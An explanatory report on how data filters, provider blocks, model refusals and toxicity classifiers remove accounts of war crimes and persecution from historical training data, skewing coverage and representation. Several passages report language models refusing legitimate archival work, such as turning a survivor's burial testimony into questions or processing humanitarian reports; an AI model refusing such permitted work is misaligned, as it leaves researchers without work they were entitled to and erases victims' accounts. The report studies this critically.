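# Removing accounts of war crimes and violence from historical training data: effects on coverage and bias

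## What is removed, at which stage, and why

People who assemble training data for language models often remove accounts of killing, torture and persecution, or lose them because a tool does not process them. War memoirs, survivor testimony and conflict reports often exist to record these events.

In a hypothetical case, a research team adds to a dataset the transcript of a long 1985 interview with a woman who survived a massacre in her village. A filter removes the pages on the shooting because they score as violent. A language model prompted to turn the rest into practice questions then refuses to process the page on the burials. The dataset keeps her accounts of her childhood, wedding and emigration.

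Her pages on the shooting are a *sensitive passage*, meaning text that a filter or a dataset's rules mark for removal or special treatment because of its content. *Exclusion* means any loss of a passage because of its content, whether a curator chose to remove it or a tool caused the loss.

### From archive to model

A training corpus is the text from which a model learns. Ciston (2025) describes a model as the saved output of a training process, similar to a very complex formula with millions or billions of adjustable values. Corpora can be enormous even when the subject is narrow. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) gathered about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, mostly from periodicals.

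Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of a passage and adjusts the model's parameters after each attempt. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions or handles a specialized task.

Good examples for fine-tuning are scarce in specialised fields, so developers increasingly use a language model to make them. *Generated training data* is text that a language model writes, translates, paraphrases or labels for training another model. *Augmentation* is the narrower practice of enlarging a dataset with altered copies of its items, such as five paraphrases of one paragraph.

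Nanomi Arachchige's (2026) doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, *Computational Analysis of Historical Narratives through Large Language Models*, used more than 3,000 Holocaust testimonies. Experts labelled 200 of them by hand. A commercial language model then marked relations such as "deported to" and "hidden in" across the whole corpus, and experts checked its labels. A language model also wrote practice queries for a search tool, because nobody had paired real queries with testimony passages. Both uses of a language model send accounts of persecution through software that may refuse to process them.

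### Five points at which a passage can drop out

**Choice of sources.** The earliest losses happen before any filter runs, when curators choose archives and publishers and whoever controls those sources grants or denies access. Kocur wanted to include the Polish National Library's digitised press, the best of the period, but the library's server blocked access in the summer of 2026. By November the same text could be downloaded without a login, but the dataset was already finished. Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) built the questions and answers in *GeopoliticalQA* from 415 reports on conflict and security. Their software collected only from English-language publications outside paywalls, so a human rights report that exists only in Arabic would have been excluded regardless of its content.

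Neither case is strictly exclusion, because the material wasn't left out for its content, but both leave a gap in the corpus. Content can also matter at this stage, when a curator rejects a whole website or publisher as too partisan or too violent. Solopova and colleagues instead kept advocacy groups and recorded each publisher's leanings. Losses at this stage can be traced only if the curator writes down what was passed over, as Kocur did.

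**Filtering of the source text.** The developer next filters the collected text. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual order as quality filtering, removal of duplicates, then toxicity filtering, which uses word lists or classifiers that score text for abusive content. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining uses simple rules that target particular web addresses or explicit profanity and remove a small amount of harmful text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes somewhat broader automated filters that removed or redacted sexual and other "not safe for work" material, along with personal data.

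Filters that do not target violence may cause greater losses than those that do. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over sentences from the web that named real people. The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed at most 4.2% of the sentences about any group studied, while two quality filters removed between 11% and 45%. Historical print is especially exposed to this kind of loss. One of Kocur's cleaning rules drops lines in which too few words are purely alphabetic, and the dropped lines held 52% of all the digits in the text. The rule thins out tables and price lists as intended, but it would probably also thin out printed lists of the dead that include ages and dates.

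At this stage the developer decides what to remove, though often with a word list or classifier that someone else made for another purpose. Developers can keep a full record of these removals. Kocur's pipeline logs every document it rejects for its content, along with the settings in force at the time, so that the document is reconsidered if the settings are later loosened. Few developers do anything similar. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers currently tend not to disclose their filtering scripts or the results.

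When a developer uses a language model to generate training data, a *provider block* can stop a request or an answer. This is a separate filter run by the company that offers the model, under rules the dataset builder usually cannot see. The block produces an error message, but this is a poor record of what was blocked. In the experiments behind *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), two providers rejected large batches of encyclopedia paragraphs with an error that identified only the whole request. One unacceptable paragraph could cause a batch of 126,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to be rejected. Finding the paragraphs responsible on one service took 105 further calls, and that service did not always give the same result twice. A pipeline that sends passages in batches can therefore lose harmless passages along with the one that triggered the filter.

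**The generating model may refuse a request that reaches it.** The company that trained the model shaped this behaviour, and the dataset builder sees only the output. A refusal arrives as ordinary text with no error attached, so a script that doesn't check for refusals may save one as a translation, or discard it with other malformed answers without counting it.

Solopova and colleagues ran a downloadable model on their own hardware because, they write, commercial services often refused geopolitical and humanitarian text by mistake, which would "silently bias the corpus toward 'safe' documents". Running the model locally avoids the provider's filter, but any tendency to refuse that the model acquired in training remains. Refusals depend on the type of service as well as the text. When the same team later sent all 5,525 question-and-answer pairs to a standard OpenAI service for scoring, it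 refused none of them, although scoring a question is a milder task than writing one from a report on a war.

**Filtering of the generated output.** Developers rarely keep everything a model produces. Solopova and colleagues had a second model score each pair on six criteria, including clarity and whether the answer stuck to its source, and kept the 4,980 pairs that got at least a middling score on all six. This removed about a tenth of the pairs. None of the criteria concerned violence, but if a model writes worse questions about fragmentary testimony than about a tidy policy brief, filtering by quality will remove more of the testimony. This is the easiest of the five losses to document, because the dataset builder controls the filtering and can easily keep the scores and rejected items.

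Losses accumulate from one stage to the next. If a filter removes a passage, the generating model never receives it. Augmentation widens the gap, because the model may produce five paraphrases of one passage and refuse to paraphrase another.

### Why developers remove such text

The most common reason for removing text is its effect on the model's later behaviour, since a model trained on hateful text can reproduce it. The corpus for Kocur's models, for example, was filtered for legibility, language and date but not for hatefulness, and the models come with a warning that they repeat the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements. Wang and colleagues report from earlier experiments that toxicity filtering lowers the risk of toxic output, but also makes the model generalise less well and become worse at recognising toxicity.

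It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats left models without that knowledge even after attempts to tamper with them. In discussing other teams' work, the paper finds no such lasting protection against toxicity, and notes that harmful training data sometimes led to safer models. This may be because models can relearn toxic language more easily than they can recover missing facts about pathogens.

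The case for removing a text also depends largely on whether it describes or quotes violence or hatred (*depiction*) or promotes it (*endorsement*). Nanomi Arachchige links Holocaust denial in model output to unreliable or extremist material in the training data. That is a good argument for removing denial literature, but it is hard to see how removing a survivor's description of a shooting would help. The distinction matters less for gore, because a text that depicts violence can be as graphic as one that endorses it, and the developer of a general assistant may reasonably not want graphic detail to appear in a schoolchild's homework.

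Some developers also have legal duties. In China, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to filter all training data for "illegal and unhealthy" information, a category tied to 29 listed types of risk. They may not use a source if more than 5% of the content sampled from it falls into this category, so the rule can also remove acceptable documents. They also need consent before training on personal information. The American research centre that translated the standard considers it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts.

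According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union's transparency rule requires companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of their training content, which covers synthetic data and includes details on the removal of illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The summary should provide some public evidence of removal at the second point, though in far less detail than a passage-by-passage record would.

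Another concern is protecting the people in the texts. Nanomi Arachchige argues that the consent forms survivors signed decades ago assumed human listeners and readers, and cannot cover a model that trains on a testimony and reuses it indefinitely. Oral historians let narrators withdraw their testimony, but the thesis contends that it cannot be completely removed from a model that has trained on it. Removing names offers limited protection, since a camp, a transport date and an unusual trade may together identify a person. A model may also reproduce part of a survivor's traumatic memory in an unrelated context, and so distress the survivor again.

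These objections are serious, but they apply to the whole testimony. A filter that deletes the account of the massacre and keeps the account of the wedding does not address consent, and it arguably treats the witness worse than using or omitting the whole testimony would. Many survivors spoke so that others would know. *T^5Score* (2024), which also used Holocaust testimonies, notes in its ethics statement that the witnesses gave their names and that the testimonies are open by design. Its researchers nonetheless promised not to share the data or the trained models without the archives' consent. Nanomi Arachchige does not conclude that testimony should stay out of models either. The remedies in the thesis include fine-tuning on survivor testimonies, diaries and official archives, with the archives' authorisation and with historians checking the output.

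The last reason is to protect the people who read the material. Annotators who spend weeks reading accounts of atrocity can develop secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to another person's trauma and has symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress. On the Lancaster project, annotators learned beforehand what they would be reading and could withdraw at any stage. Sessions lasted at most two hours, with compulsory breaks, and psychological support was available throughout. These measures protect annotators without removing any text from the corpus. The *T^5Score* project let annotators skip sections that might affect their well-being and asked them to report when they did. Skipping is a small exclusion made by a person rather than a machine, but the report leaves a record of it.

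### Two possible costs

Despite these reasons, removal has two possible drawbacks. It can reduce a dataset's coverage or introduce representational bias, and either can happen without the other. *Coverage* is how fully a dataset represents the events, places, periods, groups and kinds of source in the record it is drawn from. *Representational bias* is a systematic difference between the dataset and that record in a group's or event's share, or in how it is portrayed.

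Suppose an archive holds 100 passages from each of two villages attacked in the same war. If a filter removes 40 passages from each, the dataset loses 80, perhaps all those about the attacks, but each village still supplies half of what remains. If survivors in the second village used blunter words, the filter might instead remove 5 passages from the first village and 75 from the second. The total loss is the same, but the *retention rate*, the share of a group's passages that remains, is 95% for the first village and 25% for the second, and the second village's share of the dataset falls from half to about a fifth.

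Studies have found both problems, lost coverage and bias, outside war testimony. *SeekerGym* (2026), which tests how well models gather information from Wikipedia, reports that a provider's filter blocked every step on the articles about three Chinese political figures, leaving their coverage at zero. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment, a word list removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men.

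In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators whether they would remove each of 500 sentences from the web. The annotators could also describe what harm might follow from keeping a sentence and from removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the pretraining filters had flagged. That is a wide gap, but the exact figure deserves little weight because both annotators were linguistics students and the sample was weighted towards cases on which the automated systems disagreed.

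## Deciding which passages count as sensitive

A *false positive* is a passage that a filter flags even though the dataset's own rules allow it. A team therefore needs a written rule for what to keep before it can count a filter's mistakes. Teams can borrow a rule, but the available ones come from chat moderation, ancient history, linguistics and law, and they lead to different decisions about the same page.

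### What a written rule has to settle

A rule can identify sensitive passages by their topic or by how they describe violence. A topic rule marks every passage about killing, even a line in a regimental diary that only gives the number of the day's losses. A rule based on description marks passages that dwell on wounds and suffering, so it keeps the diary line but may remove a survivor's account. Officials tend to write more drily than witnesses speak, so a rule based on description will probably remove more testimony than official records, even if nobody intended that.

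A rule based on how a passage describes violence also needs a threshold. "Graphic" could mean that a text names an injury, or that it describes one for a page. A team can grade passages by severity instead of making a single yes-or-no decision, and then treat mild and severe passages differently. The ToxicCommons dataset, for example, grades passages on a scale from 0 to 3.

Many historical texts both depict violence and endorse it, which makes them harder to classify than a survivor's interview or a denial pamphlet. For example, a newspaper article may report a reprisal shooting with approval, and a historian of wartime opinion needs the article because of that approval. Tone is also a poor guide, since an order to burn six villages may contain no hateful language.

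Who is speaking also matters. In a trial transcript, a prosecutor may read out a letter in which a soldier describes shooting prisoners. If a rule treats perpetrators' words differently, its designers have to decide whether to attribute this passage to the soldier, the prosecutor or the court. The passage may not identify the speaker, whose name often appears pages earlier, so a tool that reads one passage at a time may misclassify evidence as a boast.

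Whether a passage counts as sensitive also depends on which period's standards are applied. A colonial administrator's report from 1905 may count as sensitive today for its vocabulary alone, but if it is judged by the standards of its own period, it stays in the training data and the model learns that vocabulary.

### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, for instance by quoting someone else. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can tell the difference. They used pairs of texts from online arguments, not war testimony. Each pair contained a hateful or false statement and a reply that challenged it, often by repeating its words. One reply repeated an antisemitic claim about greed to trace it to medieval stereotypes.

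GPT-4, the most accurate model tested, misclassified mention as use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When the task was to detect hate or misinformation, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. It wrongly flagged replies more often when it had also misclassified mention as use (15.8%) than when it had not (4.5%). Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate and missed more than a third of the hateful statements.

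GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies that countered hatred of Jews, but only about 1% of those that countered hatred of women. If that pattern holds for historical text, Holocaust testimony is at particular risk of being wrongly flagged. GPT-4 also made more errors on replies with quotation marks. Among replies to misinformation, it wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of the rest, so court records and interviews may be at risk too. It made fewer errors on replies to misinformation when the writer condemned the claim outright with words such as "lies" or "fake". Those words are missing when a witness repeats a guard's insult without comment.

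The errors fell when the researchers explained the distinction in the prompt. They defined use and mention, stated that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, and added a few worked examples. They also told the model to reason step by step, first deciding whether the text used or mentioned the words and then classifying it. False positives fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The share of truly hateful statements that GPT-4 caught also fell slightly, from 80% to 77.6%, as did the share of misinformation, from 92% to 89.6%. The instruction alone or the examples alone produced a good part of the improvement, but not all of it.

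GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models may start from a lower error rate. The larger difficulty is that the distinction between use and mention does not always match the one between endorsement and depiction. A survivor who says that soldiers shot her neighbours uses violent words in her own voice to depict what happened. A prompt about mention would protect a guard's insult that she quotes, but not necessarily her description of the shooting. A similar instruction about depiction might well help, but Gligorić and colleagues did not test one, so a dataset's rule should cover mention and depiction separately.

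### Rules written for other purposes

The closest thing to a ready-made rule comes from chat moderation. *AEGIS2.0*, an Nvidia project by Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), assembled about 34,000 prompts and chatbot exchanges to train models that screen conversations. For most categories of risk, its safety policy lists what a text should not do and what it can do. In the violence category, a text can discuss "historical events involving violence", but it should not encourage violence or describe it in unpleasantly vivid detail.

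Other categories in the same policy restrict part of what that permission allows. One bars confessions to past crimes. This makes sense in a chat, where a user may be disclosing a real offence, but in an archive a confession is often the best evidence available. The policy also bars slurs but allows text that discusses hate without inciting it, and it does not specify whether such text may contain a slur. It also bars "distasteful, offensive, or hateful" text that makes others feel grief, anger or fear, and an accurate account of a massacre will usually cause all three.

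Ghosh and colleagues told annotators to judge by context and the speaker's intent rather than individual words, and to treat their own discomfort as a cue. Relying on discomfort is reasonable for spotting veiled threats in a chat but is a poor way to assess an archive. Annotators agreed with each other about 74% of the time. They could label doubtful cases "Needs Caution", which was the majority label for 3,840 (13%) of the 29,048 human-labelled examples. The label is worth borrowing because it records the doubt and lets users of the data decide how strict to be. The team counted these cases as safe in its own models.

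The resulting screening models may not apply the exemption for history. The best-performing version's prompt lists only the category names, such as "Violence", and a longer prompt that spelled out the permissions did not consistently improve performance. The model may have learned the exemption from the annotators' labels, but it was trained on modern chat, which looks quite different from a page of testimony.

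Historians of antiquity, by contrast, mark violence in order to study it. *Automating Violence Detection and Categorization from Ancient Texts* (Abdelhalim and Regneri, 2025) uses ERIS, a Hamburg database of more than 3,000 violent passages from Greek, Roman and some medieval writing. The ERIS codebook selects passages by topic alone. It defines violence as physical harm by one person to another, however brief the mention, and includes legends such as the conquest of Troy. It excludes insults, property damage (including building fires) and the founding of colonies. The historians provisionally record arrests and banishments as violence, then discuss each case as a team before confirming the entry.

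The team discussion was lost when a machine applied the rule. Abdelhalim and Regneri included that principle when they put the codebook's principles into a prompt for GPT-4o mini, but they required the model to answer either "violent" or "non-violent". It scored 0.71 out of 1 on violent passages, on a measure that combines how many it found with how many of its finds were right. A smaller model that they trained on labelled passages and paraphrases of them scored 0.93. Part of the gap may come from differences between the models, but it suggests that a few hundred decided cases can convey a rule better than three written principles. A team that writes a rule for war memoirs should therefore keep a record of its decisions with the rule.

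Neither rule deals with words whose meaning has changed. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, published a lexicon of 19 English words with both an ordinary and a derogatory sense. They compared American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024, many from extremist forums. "Swine" occurs 37,265 times in the newspapers and 237 times in the posts, and many of the newspaper uses concern farming. "Retarded" could simply mean delayed, as when mud retarded an army's advance. A word list that doesn't distinguish senses will flag both words wherever they occur.

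A pipeline that asks one language model once to "judge by the standards of 1910" is likely to give unreliable results. Franzese and colleagues warn that models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been so. To reduce this, they first hid each word and showed the model only its dictionary definitions. They then had models judge the words that passed this step twice, once in the role of a linguist of the early twentieth century and once as a present-day specialist. Two runs of the same model had only about 20% of their words in common, and runs of two different models about 5%. The researchers therefore pooled ten runs from each model, kept the words that both models had found, and checked those by hand.

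Every word in the lexicon moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because mainstream newspapers rarely printed insults outside quotations. The lexicon can therefore help a team keep passages that used a word before it became an insult, such as an old price list for pigs, but it doesn't cover words that were insults in 1910 and are harmless now. That gap matters for a soldier's diary or a propaganda leaflet, and filling it takes a historian or a period dictionary.

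### What the law counts as a war crime

"War crime" is a legal term, and a filter said to remove "accounts of war crimes" does not measure whether an act meets the legal definition. Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, lists the acts that the court can try as war crimes. Whether an act qualifies depends on who or what was attacked, by what means and in what circumstances. Killing an enemy soldier in combat is normally lawful, but killing him after he has surrendered is a war crime. Accounts of the two killings may differ by one clause, and a rule based on how vivid or hateful a passage is would treat them alike.

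Many of the listed acts involve little or no bloodshed. Each of the three things that the ancient-text codebook leaves out has a close relative in Article 8:

- **Damage to property:** pillage is a war crime, and so is extensive destruction that military necessity does not justify.
- **Founding colonies:** an occupying power commits a war crime if it transfers parts of its own civilian population into the territory it occupies.
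- **Verbal violence:** the list includes humiliating and degrading treatment. It also includes a crime that consists entirely of words, declaring that no quarter will be given, meaning that the enemy's soldiers will be killed even if they surrender.

Toxicity rules and provider filters, such as the one for Google's Gemini with its four harm categories, do not follow these distinctions. A toxicity filter can remove a soldier's account of a lawful battle because it contains foul language, and keep a deportation order because it is worded politely. Starving civilians as a method of warfare is also on the list, and the evidence for it may be a table of rations. A quality filter that drops lines full of digits, like the one Kocur used on Polish newspapers, is more likely to remove that table than any rule about violence is.

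Article 8 would still make a poor filtering rule. It requires an armed conflict, so it doesn't cover a massacre in peacetime, although that may be genocide or a crime against humanity under other articles. The court's jurisdiction begins in July 2002, which excludes most of what a historical corpus contains. A curator who labels a passage "war crime" also makes a legal claim that a court may not have decided. It is safer to record the act described, such as pillage or the killing of prisoners. The article's list of crimes works better as a checklist for coverage, because it includes kinds of events whose removal would not show up in toxicity scores.

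### Rules set by the Chinese state

The standard that China's State Administration for Market Regulation issued in 2025 keeps the main thresholds of its predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the earlier document, which is also known as TC260-003.

Companies apply the 5% limit on "illegal and unhealthy" content to each source twice, before and after collecting from it. After filtering, assessors check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also run keyword lists or classifiers over at least 10% of the data, where at least 98% must be acceptable. TC260 previously drew the 4,000 items from the whole corpus. The current standard requires 4,000 for each type of data, so text now has its own sample, and a sample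 of 4,000 can pass with up to 160 unacceptable items.

This test measures only what remains after filtering, not how many acceptable passages the company removed, so a company can pass comfortably by removing too much.

An appendix to the standard lists the 29 types of risk that make training data unacceptable, none of them specifically about history. As written, the entry on violence covers promoting it but not depicting it. No entry names graphic detail, although a cautious company could place it under harm to another person's physical or mental health. The entries most likely to affect accounts of atrocities concern political effects, such as harming the national image, undermining national unity and spreading "false and harmful information". A calm and accurate report of killings by Chinese forces could fall under any of these. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which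 translated the standard, reads a related draft standard on training data in this way. In its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China.

History does appear elsewhere in the standard, among the subjects on which a model should not refuse to answer questions. Companies must keep a bank of at least 500 questions on these subjects, with 20 or more on each, including history, ethnicity and "heroic martyrs". The 2024 document allowed a model to refuse at most 5% of a sample from this bank. Companies therefore need models that can answer questions about the past even though some accounts of it have been left out of the training data.

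In the predecessor to the current standard, TC260 defined illegal and unhealthy information by reference to China's rules for online content, which prohibit distorting the deeds of heroes and martyrs and discourage gory or cruel material. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, commenting on the draft, noted that the draft's appendix did not fully replicate the prohibitions in those rules. The 2025 standard drops that definition and relies on the appendix, which it offers "for reference", whereas the earlier document made it binding. It also omits a clause that barred companies from training on information blocked under China's cybersecurity rules. These changes may loosen the requirements less than they seem to, because the first group of risks in the appendix still ends with any other content that the law prohibits.

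Companies may filter by keyword, and the standard describes a library of at least 10,000 terms, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in that first group. A keyword for the promotion of violence will also match a description of it, so keyword filtering can erase the distinction that the written rule draws.

### Four passages under three rules

Four invented passages make the differences concrete:

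- **Battle report:** "Mud retarded the advance, but the battalion took the ridge by noon. Enemy dead about 200, ours 31."
- **Survivor's account:** "They lined us up behind the school. My brother was holding my hand when they shot him, and I lay under him until dark."
- **Perpetrator's boast:** "We burned every house those swine had, and I would do it again."
- **Court finding:** "The accused deported 340 residents of the occupied district and settled families from his own country in their homes."

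The table applies the chat policy of Ghosh and colleagues, the codebook that Abdelhalim and Regneri used, and Article 8 read as a list of topics. It assumes that all four passages concern an armed conflict between states and that the people shot behind the school were civilians.

| Passage | Aegis 2.0 policy | Ancient-text codebook | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle report | Permitted: a historical event, told without detail | Violent | Not a war crime on these facts |
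| Survivor's account | Unclear: a historical event, but perhaps too vivid | Violent | War crime: killing civilians |
| Perpetrator's boast | Barred: a confession, with a demeaning insult | Not violent: property damage and an insult | War crime, unless military necessity required the burning |
| Court finding | Permitted | Deportation goes to team discussion; settlement does not count | War crime: deportation and transfer of settlers |

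Each rule, used as a filter, would leave a different account of the war. The chat policy removes the boast and perhaps the survivor's account, and leaves the two official documents. The codebook keeps the boast, which is the most hateful of the four passages, and removes the battle report. Article 8 leaves only the battle report, so the remaining text covers only advances and casualty figures. The survivor's account is the only passage that all three rules could remove, and the only one in which a victim speaks.

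The Chinese list would probably cover the boast as promotion of violence. Whether it covers the other three might depend on whose army was involved. A plain word list that included the 19 words collected by Franzese and colleagues would flag the boast for "swine" and the battle report for "retarded", although only the boast uses its word as an insult.

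## Detecting the passages: word lists, classifiers and cut-off scores

Training data can contain billions of words, too many to check by hand, so software applies a simpler version of the written rule. Some tools filter texts by source, others filter by the words they contain, and toxicity classifiers score how hateful, abusive or violent a text is. The choice of tool can matter as much as the rule, because each tool removes different passages.

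### Address lists

An address list blocks web pages by their URLs, without examining the text. UT1 is a collection of such lists, used mostly to control internet access in schools. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used UT1's adult list, which had about 3.7 million entries, to screen a large web crawl. The list includes several social networks where users may post adult material, so removing every listed site would also remove harmless posts.

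*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) points out that such lists may reduce pornography but do not directly address other kinds of toxic text. The lists also have little effect on scanned memoirs and old newspapers, which usually come from a library's files rather than a web crawl. They affect accounts of recent wars more, because much of that record is online. If a list includes a website that hosts testimony, the dataset loses every page on that site, however mild.

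### The word list behind C4

The best-documented word list is the one used to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Raffel and colleagues built from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. They removed every document that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where a false positive removes one suggestion rather than a whole document.

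Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) built the corpus with and without this rule and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The word list reduced C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, removing less than 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed.

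Longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word, so the filter is much more likely to remove a memoir or a trial transcript than a short news item. A listed word counts even when it is inoffensive in context. "Sex" is on the list, so the filter could remove a human rights report because one of its tables lists the dead by age and sex.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 documents excluded by the word list into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be excluded than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 of the excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual.

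The losses also varied by dialect:

| Variety of English | Documents removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These figures come from a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate dialect from vocabulary. It may have mistaken some informal web writing for a dialect. The groups also differ greatly in size, with only 0.07% of the documents left in C4 classed as African American English. The gap is still too wide to ignore, and Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text at all. They did not look separately at accounts of war, but word lists would also be more likely to remove the account of a witness who speaks informally or repeats a soldier's obscenities.

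The C4 list also caused the 4.2% loss of sentences naming Western women in Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment. Perspective removed 0.11% to 0.13% of the sentences about each group. Switching from one common filter to another could therefore change the losses more than tenfold.

Several later open corpora have dropped the single-word rule. Arnett and colleagues note that the makers of ROOTS, a multilingual corpus, removed texts with a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam, while the makers of Dolma used classifiers for hate and "not safe for work" material. *Common Corpus* (2025), which contains about 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed and public domain text, has a classifier designed for historical documents. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) describes a large corpus of historical newspapers that comes with a notice about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes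 in the text. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose technical reports do not mention any filtering of harmful text.

### How a classifier turns text into a score

Developers usually build a toxicity classifier by training a small language model on labelled texts. The model learns which patterns of words go with which label, so it can use context that a word list ignores. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a typical classifier, which gives each text a probability between 0 and 1 of being toxic. On 50,000 web documents, its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The classifier therefore reproduces Perspective's scores fairly well, presumably including some of its errors.

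The developer then chooses a *cut-off score*, the score at which a passage is removed or treated differently. Suppose three pages of a memoir score 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85. A cut-off of 0.3 removes all three, and a cut-off of 0.9 removes none. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), the documentation for the toxicity classifier it used recommends cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the developer's goals. A dataset's description should therefore give the classifier's name and version as well as the cut-off.

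Removing a single passage loses far less text than removing the whole book, although it leaves a gap in the story. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a training set of 150 books split into passages of 500 to 800 tokens. The researchers removed every passage from BookCorpus, a collection of books, that scored above their cut-offs. They did not apply this filter to books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly older works.

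Cut-offs can also become obsolete. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that Perspective has been deprecated, and names OpenAI's moderation service and three downloadable models among its likely successors. A score of 0.5 from Perspective may not be equivalent to 0.5 from any of them. If Perspective is no longer available, other researchers cannot rerun a filter that relied on it to find out what was removed.

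### Why filters trained on web text misjudge old documents

Arnett and colleagues tried existing classifiers on historical text from an earlier release of Common Corpus. Many of the passages with the highest scores were harmless by the team's own standards:

- **Archaic language:** a biblical passage about food and tithes scored 0.99.
- **Capital letters and scanning errors:** a French text that quotes the inscriptions on two church bells scored 0.97. Software had misread some of its accented letters, and the inscriptions were in capitals.
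- **Words associated with violence:** a newspaper page scored highly although it contained only advice on managing staff, an advertisement for baking powder and a report on the census. The researchers blame the phrase "fear, hate and strike" and the word "army", which the page used to compare the number of census takers with the number of soldiers.
- **Descriptions of violence:** an account of a drunken man who cut his mother's throat scored 0.99. It is certainly graphic, but Arnett and colleagues did not want to remove a text for describing violence that it does not promote.

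The third example is the most worrying for military history, where "army" may appear on every page. A classifier that reacts to the word will flag supply reports along with massacres. Scanning errors introduce a separate bias because they are more common in documents with poor paper or worn type. A camp newspaper or an underground leaflet could therefore be misclassified more often than a government gazette, regardless of content.

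Arnett and colleagues picked these examples from among the highest scores, so they illustrate the kinds of mistake but not how common they are.

### Labelling two million historical passages

The team responded by training a classifier on historical text. To do this, they built ToxicCommons, a set of 2 million passages from 13 collections of books and newspapers in nine languages. American and French material makes up half of it. The rest is in German, Italian, Spanish, Polish, Portuguese, Dutch and Latin, so the set does not cover the languages used in the archives of most of the world's wars.

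Each passage has a score from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A 0 means the text mentions stereotypes or violence objectively, and a 3 means it openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. A factual account of a massacre should therefore score 0.

The definitions of the violence dimension are less clear. The one for human annotators includes "overly graphic descriptions of violence", while the one in the language model's prompt covers text that "uncritically describes or promotes" violence, "particularly against marginalized groups". A survivor who recounts a shooting without condemning it might count as describing it uncritically.

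Human annotators labelled only 15 passages, all from American newspapers. None describes a battle or massacre, and none received a 3 for violence. Even the human labels do not follow the scale consistently. The annotators gave a 1 to a passage about a child found lying in a yard because it might upset readers, though they noted that it did not promote violence.

The researchers used these labels to choose a language model and refine its prompt. GPT-3.5 tended to score passages too low, while Claude 3 Haiku tended to score them too high and was the most likely to refuse. They chose Llama 3.1, whose scores were closest to the human ones and whose weights anyone can download, to label all 2 million passages. They did not have people check all the labels, partly because of the cost, and they also point out that their method spares annotators from reading toxic text.

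Llama 3.1, like the other models, was "very sensitive to any description of violent events", according to the researchers. One test passage reports a brawl in a grocery shop in which a man knocks out two others with a hammer. The human annotators scored it 0 for violence, and Llama scored it 2. The annotators' note that the passage contains no violence is odd, but 0 is still the right score on the team's scale because the report does not promote the fight.

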